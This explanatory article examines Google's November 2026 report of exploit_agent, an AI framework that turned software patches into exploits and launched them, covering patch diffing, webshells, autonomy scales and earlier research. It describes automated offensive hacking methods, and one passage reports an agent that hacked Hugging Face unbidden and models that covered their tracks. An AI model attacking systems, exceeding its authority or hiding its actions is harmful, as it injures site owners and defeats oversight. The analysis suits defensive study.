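# Google's November 2026 report of a fully autonomous AI cyberattack by Russian-speaking hackers

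## What Google reported in November 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

On 16 November 2026, Google reported that attackers had used artificial intelligence to find software flaws and use them to break into computers "without a human in the loop for the first time". The attackers' system, which Google's researchers call exploit_agent, monitors popular web software. When developers publish a security fix, exploit_agent infers the flaw from the fix, writes an attack for machines that have not installed it, and launches the attack by itself. Russian-language comments in the system's files suggest that its operator speaks Russian.

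Google published two texts about the attack on the same day. The full account is the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, by Aurora Blum, Kelli Vanderlee, Jess Xia and David Mainor. It is part of a quarterly series on how hackers and propagandists use AI. The other, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), is a much shorter post for general readers and is better known by the slogan "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The technology press covered the report within hours. Newsweek and The Hill followed on 17 November, both with the slogan in their headlines.

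The slogan is broader than Google's finding. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) quotes the full report, in which Google's analysts wrote that attackers had managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". That covers finding a flaw and getting in through it, but not obviously what an intruder does afterwards, such as looking around the network and copying files, although Otto's own summary has AI running the whole intrusion. Vanderlee was more careful in an interview for Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). She called the case "the first example that we identified" of an attacker using AI to discover a flaw, write the code to exploit it and gain unauthorised access to organisations.

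The phrase "that we identified" means only that this was the first case Google had observed. Others may have seen or missed earlier ones. Riley (2026) notes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google's analysts had reported no fully autonomous attacks on real targets two months earlier, in the September edition of the same series.

### Who made the report, and what they can see

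Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks hacking groups and publishes the AI Threat Tracker. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, contributed to the November report. Organisations hire Mandiant to find out what happened after a break-in, so its investigators can examine victims' machines and records, which most researchers never see.

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) lists its sources as Mandiant's investigations, GTIG's own research, and Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Because Google runs Gemini, its staff can notice when customers use the models for hacking and cut them off. CyberInsider reports that the September edition also drew on activity detected by the defences on Google's platforms.

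The evidence for exploit_agent came from a staging server (a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen material) that its owner had left exposed. The system used several "frontier" models, the most capable that AI companies offer, as well as models that ran locally. An AI company can monitor only its own service, and only the operator sees what a local model does, so Google could hardly have pieced the system together from Gemini's records alone.

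Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Google released an image of some of the Russian comments, with translations, but its case rests on the contents of a server that its own analysts examined. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that the company did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Google also did not name a group or a state. Most of the press coverage retells Google's report, so it does not independently confirm the claims about exploit_agent. There is more public evidence for other parts of the report. The security companies GreyNoise and Huntress did their own work on one of the attack campaigns it describes, and the FBI had issued an alert about one of the hacking tools three days earlier.

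Google's short post also promotes a product, Google AI Threat Defense. *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026), a report for The Hill, describes the product as combining Gemini and other models with automated patching and Mandiant's expertise. Google's commercial interest is a reason to read the slogan with some caution, but it has little bearing on whether the server existed or what was on it.

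### The vocabulary, with a school website as the example

Suppose a secondary school runs its website on free publishing software that thousands of other schools also use. Pupils hand in homework through a form on the site. The form should accept only documents, but because of a programmer's mistake it also accepts programs, and the server will run them. The mistake is a **vulnerability**, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend to allow. An **exploit** is the code, or the sequence of requests, that makes use of the flaw. In this example, it is a file written so that the form accepts it and the server runs it. Writing an exploit takes skill and time, but it may then work on the website of every other school that uses the same software.

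When the makers learn of the mistake, they write and publish a **patch**, a correction to the software. The patch doesn't protect the school until someone there installs it, and the person in charge of the website may be a chemistry teacher busy with other work.

A **zero-day** is a flaw that intruders exploit before the makers know of it or have a fix, so called because the makers have had zero days to repair it. An **n-day** is a flaw that is already public or patched but is still present on machines whose owners have not updated them. The chemistry teacher can do very little about a zero-day but can fix an n-day by installing the update.

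N-days give attackers an advantage. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* that they come with the changed code, the release notes and often published research. Anyone can compare the old version of the school's software with the new one, see that the homework form now checks what kind of file it receives, and infer that the old version did not. This method is called **patch comparison**, and exploit_agent uses it.

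An intruder who gets in through the homework form will often want to return, and one way to do so is to leave a **webshell**, a script planted on a web server that lets the intruder control it remotely. Installing the patch afterwards fixes the form but does not remove the script, so the intruder could still control the school's server. Google's analysts found scripts for planting webshells on the exposed machine, and others for deleting webshells that rival attackers had left.

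The school could also hire a security firm to try all of this first and report the weaknesses it finds. This kind of authorised attack is called **penetration testing**. Testers differ from criminals mainly in having permission. They do much the same work, so a tool written for testers and released free online is just as useful to criminals.

A person at a keyboard could carry out every step described so far. An **AI agent** is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, that runs tools in a loop, reads the results and chooses its next step. On the school's website, an agent might request the homework page, submit a file, read the error message and try a different file. An **agent framework** is the software around the model. It gives one or more agents tools, memory and a division of labour, so that one agent might study the patch while another writes the exploit and a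 third tests it.

A **human in the loop** is a person who must decide or approve something while an operation is running, such as someone who sees the school's address on a screen and has to click "yes" before the attack goes ahead. Google claims that exploit_agent needs no such person, though people still had to build the system and give it access to AI models. According to Mancini, the company's analysts judged that the threat had reached "Stage 5" on Google's own scale for the growth of AI attacks, at which AI carries out several steps of an attack with at least one human operator involved. That is hard to reconcile with the slogan, unless the operator's part ended with setting the system up.

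### The main findings

The exploit_agent case took most of the headlines, but the report ranges more widely. Its main findings are these:

- Attackers used exploit_agent to turn patches for popular web applications into exploits and to run those exploits automatically.
- Several groups, some of them after money and some apparently spying for China, have used free penetration-testing frameworks such as ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI in real intrusions.
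- One group with links to China is building an automated attack framework of its own, probably for espionage.
- Attackers are exploiting more flaws, and sooner: Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, against an average of eight a month in 2025.
- Many AI-written exploits are duds: after the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work.
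- Criminals steal access to paid AI services and resell it, at a cost to some victims of more than $100,000 in a single day.
- State-backed hackers, including some with links to North Korea, use AI to help develop malicious software and break into systems.
- Propagandists use AI for much more than writing posts: one commercial contractor was building a platform, with help from Gemini, to run more than 100,000 social media accounts.
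- The new attack frameworks are noisy, and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

Very little of this involves new ways of breaking in. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said in a statement quoted by Matthews that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and on a larger scale. In the example, the school's problem is still the update that nobody installed, but the school now has less time to install it safely, and an attacker can try more schools at once.

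### What Google observed, inferred and forecast

Google's analysts observed the server and its contents. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) lists what was there: the framework with its connections to several AI models, a configuration file with comments in Russian, data stolen from victims, and scripts for guessing passwords and handling webshells. This is good evidence that someone had built such a system and had victims.

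It is weaker evidence that the system compromised the victims, because the stolen data could also have come through the password-guessing scripts, which need no AI and no software flaw. Vanderlee's statement gives that claim some support, because she described exploitation that gained access to organisations, and she has presumably seen more than Google has published. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology whom Information Age asked for comment, was more cautious, crediting the attackers only with having built something that could turn a new patch into an "attempted break-in". Without a count of successful break-ins, readers cannot tell whether exploit_agent was a productive criminal tool or an experiment that had worked a few times.

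Several of the report's other statements are inferences, though headlines tend to present them as facts. The Russian-language comments suggest that a Russian speaker wrote or ran the system, but Information Age says only that this "may have been" so. Records on the server concerned French media, entertainment and education websites, so the analysts concluded that the operator was particularly interested in such sites. They also suggested that attackers might use AI on n-days instead of hunting for zero-days because a patch gives the model a limited amount of material to search, which makes the work more efficient. This explanation is plausible and fits the design of exploit_agent, but the analysts did not find it written down.

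Judgements about who or what wrote a piece of code need the same care. Google's analysts thought that most of the failed PHP exploits were probably AI-generated. Riley reports a similar belief about an August campaign against PaperCut's print-management software, in which attackers hit hundreds of organisations. Although the attacks are well established, observers usually have to infer AI's part in them from the speed of the work and the look of the code. The exploit_agent server was unusual because it held the AI system itself.

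The analysts called it "highly likely" that attackers will keep using such frameworks against organisations worldwide, because the frameworks take little skill to start using, are easy to extend with new exploits and can attack many targets at once. This is a fairly safe prediction, since several groups were already doing it when the report came out.

The analysts also expect the tools to need less human involvement and become harder to detect as the underlying models improve. In the November report, they wrote that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". An agent that tries every approach it can generate fills the target's logs with failed attempts, and defenders can learn to recognise the pattern. More capable models might make fewer such attempts, or an operator might instruct them to work slowly. Working slowly would give up some of the speed that makes the tools attractive, though,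 and speed matters a lot against an n-day because more owners install the patch each day.

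## How the system called exploit_agent turned software patches into attacks

Google's analysts could describe exploit_agent in some detail because its operator had left the staging server open to the internet. Le Fil IA's *Google a découvert des agents IA pirates à l'assaut de plusieurs sites français* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article on the French technology site 01net, traces the whole inquiry to that mistake. Neither Otto nor Riley explains how the analysts found the server, but security companies routinely scan the internet for open servers, and attackers often leave them open.

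In July, *WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed* (Underhill, 2026) described another exposed server, which showed how attackers had automated break-ins at thousands of sites running the website software WordPress. In August, Panwar, of the security company CloudSEK, described a Chinese-speaking criminal who used AI coding agents to do the work of a hacking crew. The criminal's entire working folder, including stolen data, was open to the public.

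Finds like these are valuable because the attacker's own machine holds the program, while a victim's records show the requests that arrived but rarely whether a person or a program wrote them. But open servers are a biased sample, since the people who leave them open are careless. Someone more careful could be running a better version of exploit_agent that nobody has found. Information Age describes Google's find as an installation of exploit_agent on one server, which doesn't rule out other copies.

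### Why a fix discloses the flaw it removes

Suppose the school's website software also lets teachers change pupils' marks online. When the old version receives a request to change a mark, it looks up the pupil and records the new mark. The new version has one extra line at the start that refuses the request if the sender is not logged in as a teacher.

Although the patch contains no attack, anyone who compares the two versions can see that the old one would accept a new mark from a pupil or a stranger. The extra line also shows where in the program the mistake was and what kind of request reaches it. Without the patch, someone looking for the same mistake might have to read the whole program, not knowing whether there was anything to find.

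Developers can't do much about this. Craig Costello, a computer scientist, told Information Age that "a patch is public the moment it's released". Developers can keep the release notes vague or publish the fix among dozens of unrelated changes, and either may delay attackers. But the new version has to contain the missing check, and most web software reaches users as readable code.

AI can also find flaws without a patch. CyberInsider reports that Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra examine a clean copy of WordPress. Kues told the model not to use lists of changes or patch comparisons on the internet, because he wanted a flaw that nobody had reported. The model first found a way for a stranger to insert instructions into the site's database, then built a longer attack from it. Attackers were soon exploiting the flaws.

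Kues's model had all of WordPress to search, whereas exploit_agent starts from the lines that changed.

### Patch comparison before language models

People compared patches by hand long before language models existed. In 2008 David Brumley and three colleagues showed that a computer could do the whole job, in a paper called *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. They noticed that many patches add a check on what a program will accept. The task is then to find an input x that the old program, P, accepts and the patched program, P′, rejects. For the school, x would be a non-teacher's request to change a mark.

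Their system located the new checks, turned the route through the program into a set of equations, and used another program to solve them for x. It produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from patches distributed through Windows Update. The paper warned that because such updates reached users at different times, the first people to receive a patch could use it to attack those still waiting.

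The equations also limited the method to patches that added a check, and to cases where the solving program could handle the route leading to it. A language model can read variable names and programmers' comments, and it can make sense of a fix that rearranges the code without adding a check. But it is less reliable, because its explanation of a patch may be wrong, whereas a solution to the equations at least satisfies them.

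In a 2024 study summarized by the security company IONIX, Fang and colleagues had AI agents try to exploit 15 real flaws that were already public. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, exploited 87% of the flaws when it had their public descriptions, but only 7% when it did not. So the agent's main difficulty was finding the flaw, and a patch removes much of that difficulty.

Models have since improved a great deal. Forescout, another security company, found that 93% of the models it tested failed to develop an exploit. A year later, half of the models it tested could produce a working exploit by themselves. nebelwelt's *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post from April 2026, describes a similar change. The systems of 2025 mostly wrote reports of flaws that led nowhere, while the newer agents could start with an input that crashed a program and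 develop it step by step into a complete attack.

Heelan (2026) set a harder test in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He gave agents a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code, and switched on modern protections that make such flaws difficult to exploit. The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. Those using GPT-5.2 succeeded in every scenario, and those using Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in all but two. A missing permission check in a web application is usually much easier to exploit, because the attacker doesn't have to defeat memory protections. Heelan published his results in January, so exploit_agent did not need any ability that the public models lacked ten months before Google's report.

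### From an update to an attack

exploit_agent begins by watching. It keeps checking popular web applications for new versions, and when developers publish a fix it has two copies of the code to work with, one from before and one from after. There is nothing to collect if a company runs its software only on its own machines, because the company can then repair a flaw without publishing a line. And if the updates install themselves within hours, the system may have its two copies but few sites left to attack.

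Comparing the copies requires no AI, since programmers use simple tools every day that list each line that differs between two versions. But an update to a large program may alter thousands of lines, and perhaps only one of the changes fixes a security flaw. Most of the altered lines might concern translations or the colour of a button, and a developer may spread the security fix over several files.

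A language model then has to work out which line is the important one and what was wrong before. It produces a hypothesis, such as "the old version lets a stranger change marks". The model can miss the important line or report a flaw where there was none. For example, the old version of the school software might already have blocked strangers at the login page, in which case the new line only repeats an existing check.

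Developers who use automatic tools to look for flaws often face false alarms of this sort. *AXE* (2026) presents a group of AI agents that sort real flaws from false alarms by trying to exploit each reported flaw. The agents receive only the type of weakness and its location in the code. They make a plan, read the source, run the program, and revise the plan based on the results. AXE is meant for defenders, but comparing the code before and after a patch reveals roughly the same two pieces of information, so an attacker could use the same approach.

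Next, exploit_agent drafts the exploit, which needs a correct hypothesis but also has to suit the target websites. Two schools may run the same software at different addresses on their sites, with different settings and form field names, and a small mismatch can make the exploit fail. Testing on a private copy first would help, but Otto and Riley go straight from the draft to the attack and mention no such test. If there was none, the drafts were first tried on real websites, and many probably failed, as most of the hurried exploits for the PHP flaws did in October.

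Finally, the system runs the exploit. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), retelling an article by BleepingComputer, lists two tasks for this stage, checking whether vulnerable sites could be entered and gathering information about those that had been compromised. An attempt can still fail if the owner has installed the patch, a firewall blocks the request, or the school switched off online marks years ago. The phrase "executed automatically", used in several accounts, therefore covers failed attempts as well as break-ins.

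The system can fail at many points, but each failure takes little of the operator's time. In an invented example, the model correctly identifies the flaw in seven patches out of ten and writes a working exploit for half of those seven. Its success rate is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so about two patches in three yield nothing. But if the operator can reach 1,000 sites that use the software, and half of them have not updated, one good exploit opens 500 sites. The failures would matter more to a specialist who spent two days on every patch than to someone whose program runs overnight, though that person still has to pay for the AI models.

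### Why the system used several models

Information Age reports the mixture of frontier and local models without giving Google's reason for it, so one has to infer the advantages.

Cost is probably one reason to run a small model on the operator's own machine. A system that constantly monitors popular software will encounter many updates with no security fix. The small model could discard most of these for little more than the price of electricity, leaving the promising ones for the expensive frontier models.

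Running a model on their own hardware also gives attackers control, because no company can refuse their requests or close their account. With several models connected, the operator could keep working after losing one.

Local models used to be a poor substitute for this kind of work, but the gap has narrowed. Forescout named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 as the two most capable models in its tests, and Moonshot, a Chinese company, lets anyone download Kimi K2.5. Running a model that large takes expensive equipment, though, and neither Riley nor Information Age identifies the models that exploit_agent used. The operator may have used a much smaller model.

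According to Otto, a comment in the configuration file instructed the user to enter API keys for "auto-exploitation" there and not in a chat. An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer to an online service. The label suggests that the attacking part of the system relied at least partly on outside services, most likely the frontier models, although API keys also give access to many other services. The operator may also have used a mixture of models simply because they were available, and not to divide the work between them.

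### What the Spectra excerpt adds

Google published an excerpt from the system's work on Spectra, an add-on that gives WordPress users extra building blocks for designing pages. Faisal reports that the excerpt shows exploit_agent examining the access controls of version 2.19.25, the rules about who may do what. The missing check on the school's marks was a rule of this kind.

The excerpt is useful because it shows the system at work on real, widely used software. But as Lazzaroni (2026) notes in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, the analysis does not in itself prove that Spectra had an exploitable vulnerability. A security tester could write very similar notes about a program that turned out to be sound.

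Faisal and Lazzaroni also don't say whether version 2.19.25 came before or after a security fix. If it came before, the excerpt probably shows the system working backwards from a patch, as Google describes. If it was the newest version at the time, the system may also have been looking for flaws that nobody had fixed yet, which would make exploit_agent a broader tool than the accounts suggest. The excerpt alone isn't enough to determine which is true.

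### The other tools, and what remains unknown

The server's other contents were more conventional. Some scripts did reconnaissance, which means finding out what is on a network and what else an intruder can reach from there. Others guessed passwords, and Lazzaroni also mentions tools that searched for login details.

The script that deleted rivals' webshells would be useful to an attacker because a second intruder on the same website might steal the same data and sell it first, or behave so clumsily that the owner notices and shuts everyone out. The script also suggests that the operator expected to find rivals on the targeted sites. If so, other criminals had already broken into at least some of them, and those sites are unlikely to have been very hard to enter.

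Attackers have used scripts like these for decades. Otto and Riley list them alongside exploit_agent but don't explain how they were used together. The agents may have started the scripts themselves once they were inside a site, or a person may have run them by hand. The second possibility would weaken the claim of full automation, because the AI would only have broken in and a person would have done the rest.

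It is also unclear how well exploit_agent worked at breaking into systems. Google did not say how many break-ins succeeded or name the French organisations, and Lazzaroni points out that it did not confirm that all of them had been compromised. Matthews, Otto and Riley do not identify any specific flaw that exploit_agent successfully exploited. They describe what was taken only as data stolen from victims, which could mean anything from a list of newsletter subscribers to the contents of a newsroom's mailboxes.

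The server's records of the agents' work, if it kept any, could provide better evidence. They might show the agents receiving a patch, producing an exploit, and getting a response from a particular website that indicated success. That website's own records should then show the same request at the same time. Google's analysts may well have matched such records, which would explain why Kelli Vanderlee spoke of unauthorised access to organisations.

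### The traces such systems leave

Riley links the noise Google's analysts noticed in the new attack frameworks to the agents' freedom to act. An agent may lack the fear of discovery and the idea of what will work that a human intruder usually has to some degree. Vanderlee told Information Age that agents now explore several routes and "troubleshoot errors" by themselves within seconds or minutes.

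Lazzaroni gives an example from ARTEX, one of the penetration-testing frameworks that criminals have adopted. In one intrusion, ARTEX produced 27 recorded events in 23 seconds while testing its permissions in an Amazon cloud account. Each event was a slightly different attempt, and few people vary their attempts that quickly at a keyboard.

On the school's website, the trace might be a burst of slightly different requests to change a mark, all from the same address, the day after the makers fixed that page. Someone who knew about the patch would recognise the burst at once. The school could block the address, install the update and check whether any of the requests had succeeded.

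This assumes someone is looking. A bank may have staff who watch for such bursts at night, but a small news site or a school often has nobody to do so, and its records may go unread until after the damage. Even a watchful owner may be too late if the third attempt works. Google's remark is also about the frameworks as a group, and Riley and Otto don't say how many failed attempts exploit_agent made. A well-drafted exploit might need only one request, which would be easy to overlook among ordinary visits. If the school kept no records, the webshell might be the only sign of the break-in.

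## How much of the work was done without people

A burst of requests in a website's records may show that a program was at work, but not whether anyone was supervising it or who picked the website. Google's claim is about supervision. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quotes the analysts as writing that the agents "automatically develop exploits without human intervention". A person could still do plenty before the agents start and after they finish.

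### What "without a human in the loop" rules out

If exploit_agent's operator had to confirm each website before the attack went ahead, there was a human in the loop and Google's claim is false. People who study automated weapons also speak of a human *on* the loop, who watches and can step in, but whose approval isn't needed for the work to continue. An operator who occasionally read the results and switched the system off when something looked wrong would be on the loop. Google's claim could still be true in that case, even if the operator watched all day.

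"Fully autonomous" has no agreed meaning. It may mean that nobody approves the steps, that nobody supervises, or that nobody chose the goal, and the press accounts differ accordingly. Otto writes that no human was involved "at any stage of the intrusion". Inside IT's headline, *KI-Agent entwickelt Exploits erstmals voll automatisch* (2026), describes only exploit development as fully automatic, whereas Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) extends the autonomy to attacks on real targets. Matthews describes "little or no human intervention", and Lazzaroni describes limited intervention.

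Some of these accounts can be true together. If the operator gave the system a list of websites on Monday and came back on Friday, no human was in the loop during the week, and human intervention was also limited. Otto's version is harder to defend because Google has published so little about what happened after the break-in.

### Google's own scale

The threat has reached stage 5 on Google's scale. Mancini reports that this stage means AI has carried out "multiple attack lifecycle stages" with at least one human operator involved. The attack lifecycle is the usual course of a break-in, which Mandiant has long divided into eight stages, starting with reconnaissance and the first compromise and ending when the intruders achieve their goal.

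exploit_agent fits this definition. It studies the software that its targets use and then tries to break in, which makes at least two stages, and a person set it up.

Many less autonomous attacks would also fit the definition of Stage 5. It counts the stages of an attack that AI carries out and sets no limit on what people do, so an attack in which someone approved every step could still qualify. The same apparently goes for the 2025 spying campaign, in which people kept the main decisions and AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate. So placing exploit_agent at Stage 5 doesn't establish that it ran alone. Google may not have meant the scale to show this, since Mancini describes it as a measure of the overall threat and not as a grade for single attacks.

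Mancini doesn't name or define Stages 1 to 4, or say whether there is anything above Stage 5. Otto, Matthews, Lazzaroni and The Jerusalem Post don't mention the scale. Guessing at the lower stages would be a mistake, because the wording of Stage 5 is not what most people would expect of the fifth step on such a scale.

A rougher progression is better documented. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that Google described a move from simple prompting to AI-assisted automation and then to agentic operations. In simple prompting, a person asks a model for something and does the rest. Most of Otto's examples of how attackers used AI until recently, such as writing phishing emails and summarising stolen data, fit this stage. An invented example of AI-assisted automation is a script that sends every stolen document to a model and files the answers.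 A person has fixed the steps in advance, and the model does one of them.

In agentic operations the model also chooses the next step. Google's September edition described an attacker who stole thousands of login details in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and written playbooks. The resulting system fixed its own errors and changed its internet addresses without an operator, but a person had carried out the initial break-in and written the plan.

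That edition reported no fully autonomous attacks. More specifically, according to CyberInsider, Google had not seen anyone run a system that both discovered and exploited *zero-days* in real targets by itself. The attack reported in November doesn't quite meet that description, because the flaws that exploit_agent is known to look for are n-days. Google's November wording, "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", doesn't mention zero-days. The change since September is real, but smaller than comparing the two reports might suggest.

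### The work left to the operator

Somebody had to build, or at least assemble, exploit_agent. Anthropic's *attack navigator*, an analysis of how attackers use AI models, predicts that the most dangerous attackers will increasingly stand out by their "scaffolding", the code and tools they put around a model so that it can carry out one stage of an attack after another. If so, much of an operator's skill goes into the system before the first attack, which partly explains the absence of a skilled person during the attack.

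AI coding assistants often leave notes like the comment about entering API keys in the configuration file and not in a chat, so one may have written parts of the system for the operator, including that comment. The comment may instead refer to a chat window in exploit_agent itself. That would matter more for the question of autonomy, because someone who can talk to the agents during an attack can also steer them. Otto's description is consistent with both explanations.

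The same comment is the best evidence that people did routine work. Somebody had to get accounts with AI companies, legitimately or not, copy the account keys into the file, and replace accounts that the companies closed. An agent could probably do some of this, but none of the reports describes exploit_agent doing so.

A person probably chose the targets too. WordPress and similar programs run websites all over the world, so a system that attacked every site with the right flaw would have had victims in dozens of countries, but the records on the server pointed to French ones. Someone may have wanted those sites in particular, or may have started with a list of addresses that happened to be French. Either way, the list probably came from the operator. It is less clear who chose which software to watch. The operator may have named each program or told the agents to find popular ones.

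Starting the system may have taken one command, but to profit from the stolen data, someone still has to sell it, threaten to publish it or hand it to an employer. Google has not described what the operator did with the data.

These remaining jobs are also the ones most likely to get an attacker caught. A payment or a rented server can lead investigators to a name, and in this case the comments revealed the attackers' language. Attackers therefore have a reason besides saving time to hand these jobs to an agent. Doing so carries a different risk, because an agent managing the accounts and servers can also make the kind of mistake that left this server open.

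### A single run, a campaign and the choice of goals

The evidence that the system worked without people is strongest for a single run, which starts when a patch appears and ends when the resulting attack has worked or failed. Google's analysts had the system's own files, so they could see how one step led to the next. The main gap in the evidence is still what happened after the break-in.

A campaign consists of many runs over weeks or months, during which things go wrong, such as an AI company blocking an account or the server running out of space. The Jerusalem Post quotes Google as writing that the agents "continuously compare" code from before and after each patch, which suggests that they moved from one patch to the next without anyone restarting them. But the published accounts don't include how long the system ran or how often its operator had to repair it. A system that finishes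 each run alone could still need attention every morning, or it could go a month without any. Going a month would be much more worrying, because one person could then look after dozens of copies.

The operator set the goals, and exploit_agent seems to have done what its owner built it to do. Nobody has suggested that the agents decided for themselves to rob French websites. In July, by contrast, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and as far as anyone has reported, no person wanted that break-in. Mancini describes models that escaped their human prompts and covered their tracks, and Otto notes that the attack did not appear to be aimed at specific targets.

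So the OpenAI agent was more autonomous in its aims, even though it belonged to a company that had every reason to stop it. exploit_agent was the more ordinary case of a criminal using a tool, though one that needed very little attention. Ranking the two by autonomy would mean deciding which kind of independence counts for more. The difference may not matter much to a victim, but it matters to a court and to anyone trying to prevent the next case, because the response to a criminal's tool is to catch the criminal, while a disobedient agent has to be changed.

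### How other scales would classify it

*Cybersecurity AI: The Dangerous Gap Between Automation and Autonomy* (June 2025) draws on robotics to distinguish automated systems, which follow a procedure set by people, from autonomous ones, which can also handle situations their designers did not foresee. It uses a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, and no system had reached Level 5 at the time. The paper placed penetration-testing tools then sold as "autonomous" at Level 3 or 4. These tools could carry out long sequences of attacks, but people still reviewed unusual cases and made the strategic decisions.

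The paper warns that customers may believe the label and stop supervising a tool that still needs supervision. Robots have failed badly in situations outside their programming, and in security an opponent looks for those situations.

exploit_agent probably belongs at Level 4 on this scale, because it appears to handle a run without help but a person seems to have made the strategic choices. Google puts it at Stage 5 on its own scale. Someone who knew only the robotics-style scale would take "5" to mean that no people were needed, but Google's definition includes at least one person.

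Criminals can also reach a high level of autonomy more easily than honest testers can. In 2025 an AI system from the company XBOW topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where companies pay for reports of flaws in their software. XBOW's staff reviewed the system's findings before submitting them, partly because the site's rules required it. A tester who sends in false reports annoys clients, and one who attacks the wrong company may be breaking the law. A criminal has neither worry and loses almost nothing from a failed attack on the wrong website, so he can remove the reviewer and make the same software more autonomous without improving the AI.

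A guide described in *SEC536*, a course on testing AI systems from SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, sets an agent's level of autonomy separately for each kind of action: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. It has five levels, starting with Manual, where a person does all the work, and Advisory, where the AI only recommends an action. The level varies by action because some mistakes do more harm than others. Nobody can unsend a message, for instance, and a wrong deletion may be permanent. An agent that deals with phishing might read mailboxes by itself but need a person's approval for each deletion.

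Applied to exploit_agent, this gives a more informative answer than either of the numbered scales:

| Kind of action | What exploit_agent did | Who was in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Collected and compared versions of software | The agents |
| Sending | Launched exploits at websites | The agents, at targets a person had probably chosen |
| Spending | Used paid AI models, if the keys were for those | The agents, with keys that a person supplied |
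| Writing | Scripts on the server planted webshells | Unclear |
| Deleting | A script removed rivals' webshells | Unclear |

The "unclear" entries matter most to a website's owner because an intruder does lasting damage by writing and deleting. The three scales would also disagree most about these entries. Suppose agents broke into the school's website by themselves but waited for a person before deleting anything. Google's Stage 5 would cover the attack if the agents had handled several stages. *Cybersecurity AI* would rate it lower because of the human review. SANS's guide would put sending at a high level and deleting at a low one, with no overall rating.

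Investigators usually describe break-ins using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Anthropic points out that ATT&CK has no entry for an AI directing an attack without human intervention, so an investigator who followed the catalogue would list the same techniques for exploit_agent as for a person who carried out the same attack.

### Worms, exploit kits and the sceptics' case

A sceptic could accept everything Google reported and still deny that it was new. If autonomy means running without people, exploit_agent had less of it than Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, and nobody guided Slammer after its release. At first the number of infected machines doubled about every eight and a half seconds, and within ten minutes Slammer had reached more than 90 percent of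 the machines it could infect. It needed no API keys or central server, and its author could not have recalled it.

Criminals later made a business of unattended attacks by renting out exploit kits such as Blackhole, which was popular in the early 2010s. When someone visited a booby-trapped web page, the kit checked which browser and add-ons they had, picked a suitable exploit from its stock and installed malicious software. The customer who rented the kit didn't have to do anything during the attack.

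The sceptic can add that exploit_agent also follows a fixed routine, in an order that a person chose. *Cybersecurity AI* would call much of that automation. Lazzaroni cites the tools' mistakes and easily detected activity, and concludes that attackers have not yet achieved total autonomy. Google expects the need for human involvement to fall, which implies that some remains.

The point about mistakes is the weakest part of this case, because mistakes reduce autonomy only if someone has to correct them. A worm that crashes half the machines it reaches is still running by itself. The Jerusalem Post quotes Politico as saying that earlier AI attacks often needed skilled hackers "to guide them or fix mistakes". But exploit_agent's operator could ignore a failed exploit and let the system go on to the next patch.

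The comparison with worms is much stronger. The best reply is that Slammer and Blackhole delivered attacks without people, but a person had worked out each attack beforehand. Slammer's author built on code that a security researcher, David Litchfield, had written to demonstrate the flaw, and Blackhole's makers had to write, copy or buy every exploit in their stock. Google says exploit_agent works out the attack itself. Its routine may be fixed, but the exploit it produces depends on a patch that its builder had never seen.

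Even this had precedents. David Brumley's group generated exploits from patches in 2008. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in Las Vegas in which seven machines found flaws, wrote exploits and repaired their own software with no human help. The winner came from a company Brumley had co-founded. But the machines attacked programs the organisers had written for the contest, on a closed network. exploit_agent apparently did similar work on software that real websites use, for someone who was stealing from those sites.

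This also changes what a patch can do for defenders. Six months before the Slammer worm appeared, Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used, and a machine with that fix was permanently safe from it. Blackhole's exploits became less useful as people updated their browsers, until its makers added new ones. A website owner can still block any one of exploit_agent's exploits by installing the update. But the system can use the next update to make another exploit, without its operator having to find or buy anything.

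## How fast patches are now turned into exploits

exploit_agent is useful to its operator only if its exploits reach websites before the owners install the patch. Researchers measure this race by the **time to exploit**, the interval between the release of a patch, or the first public description of a flaw, and the first known attack that uses the flaw. If the makers of the school's website software publish a fix on 1 March and an intruder first uses the flaw on 6 March, the time to exploit is five days. If investigators later learn that someone had been using it since 20 February, the figure becomes minus nine.

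### Why the measurement is uncertain

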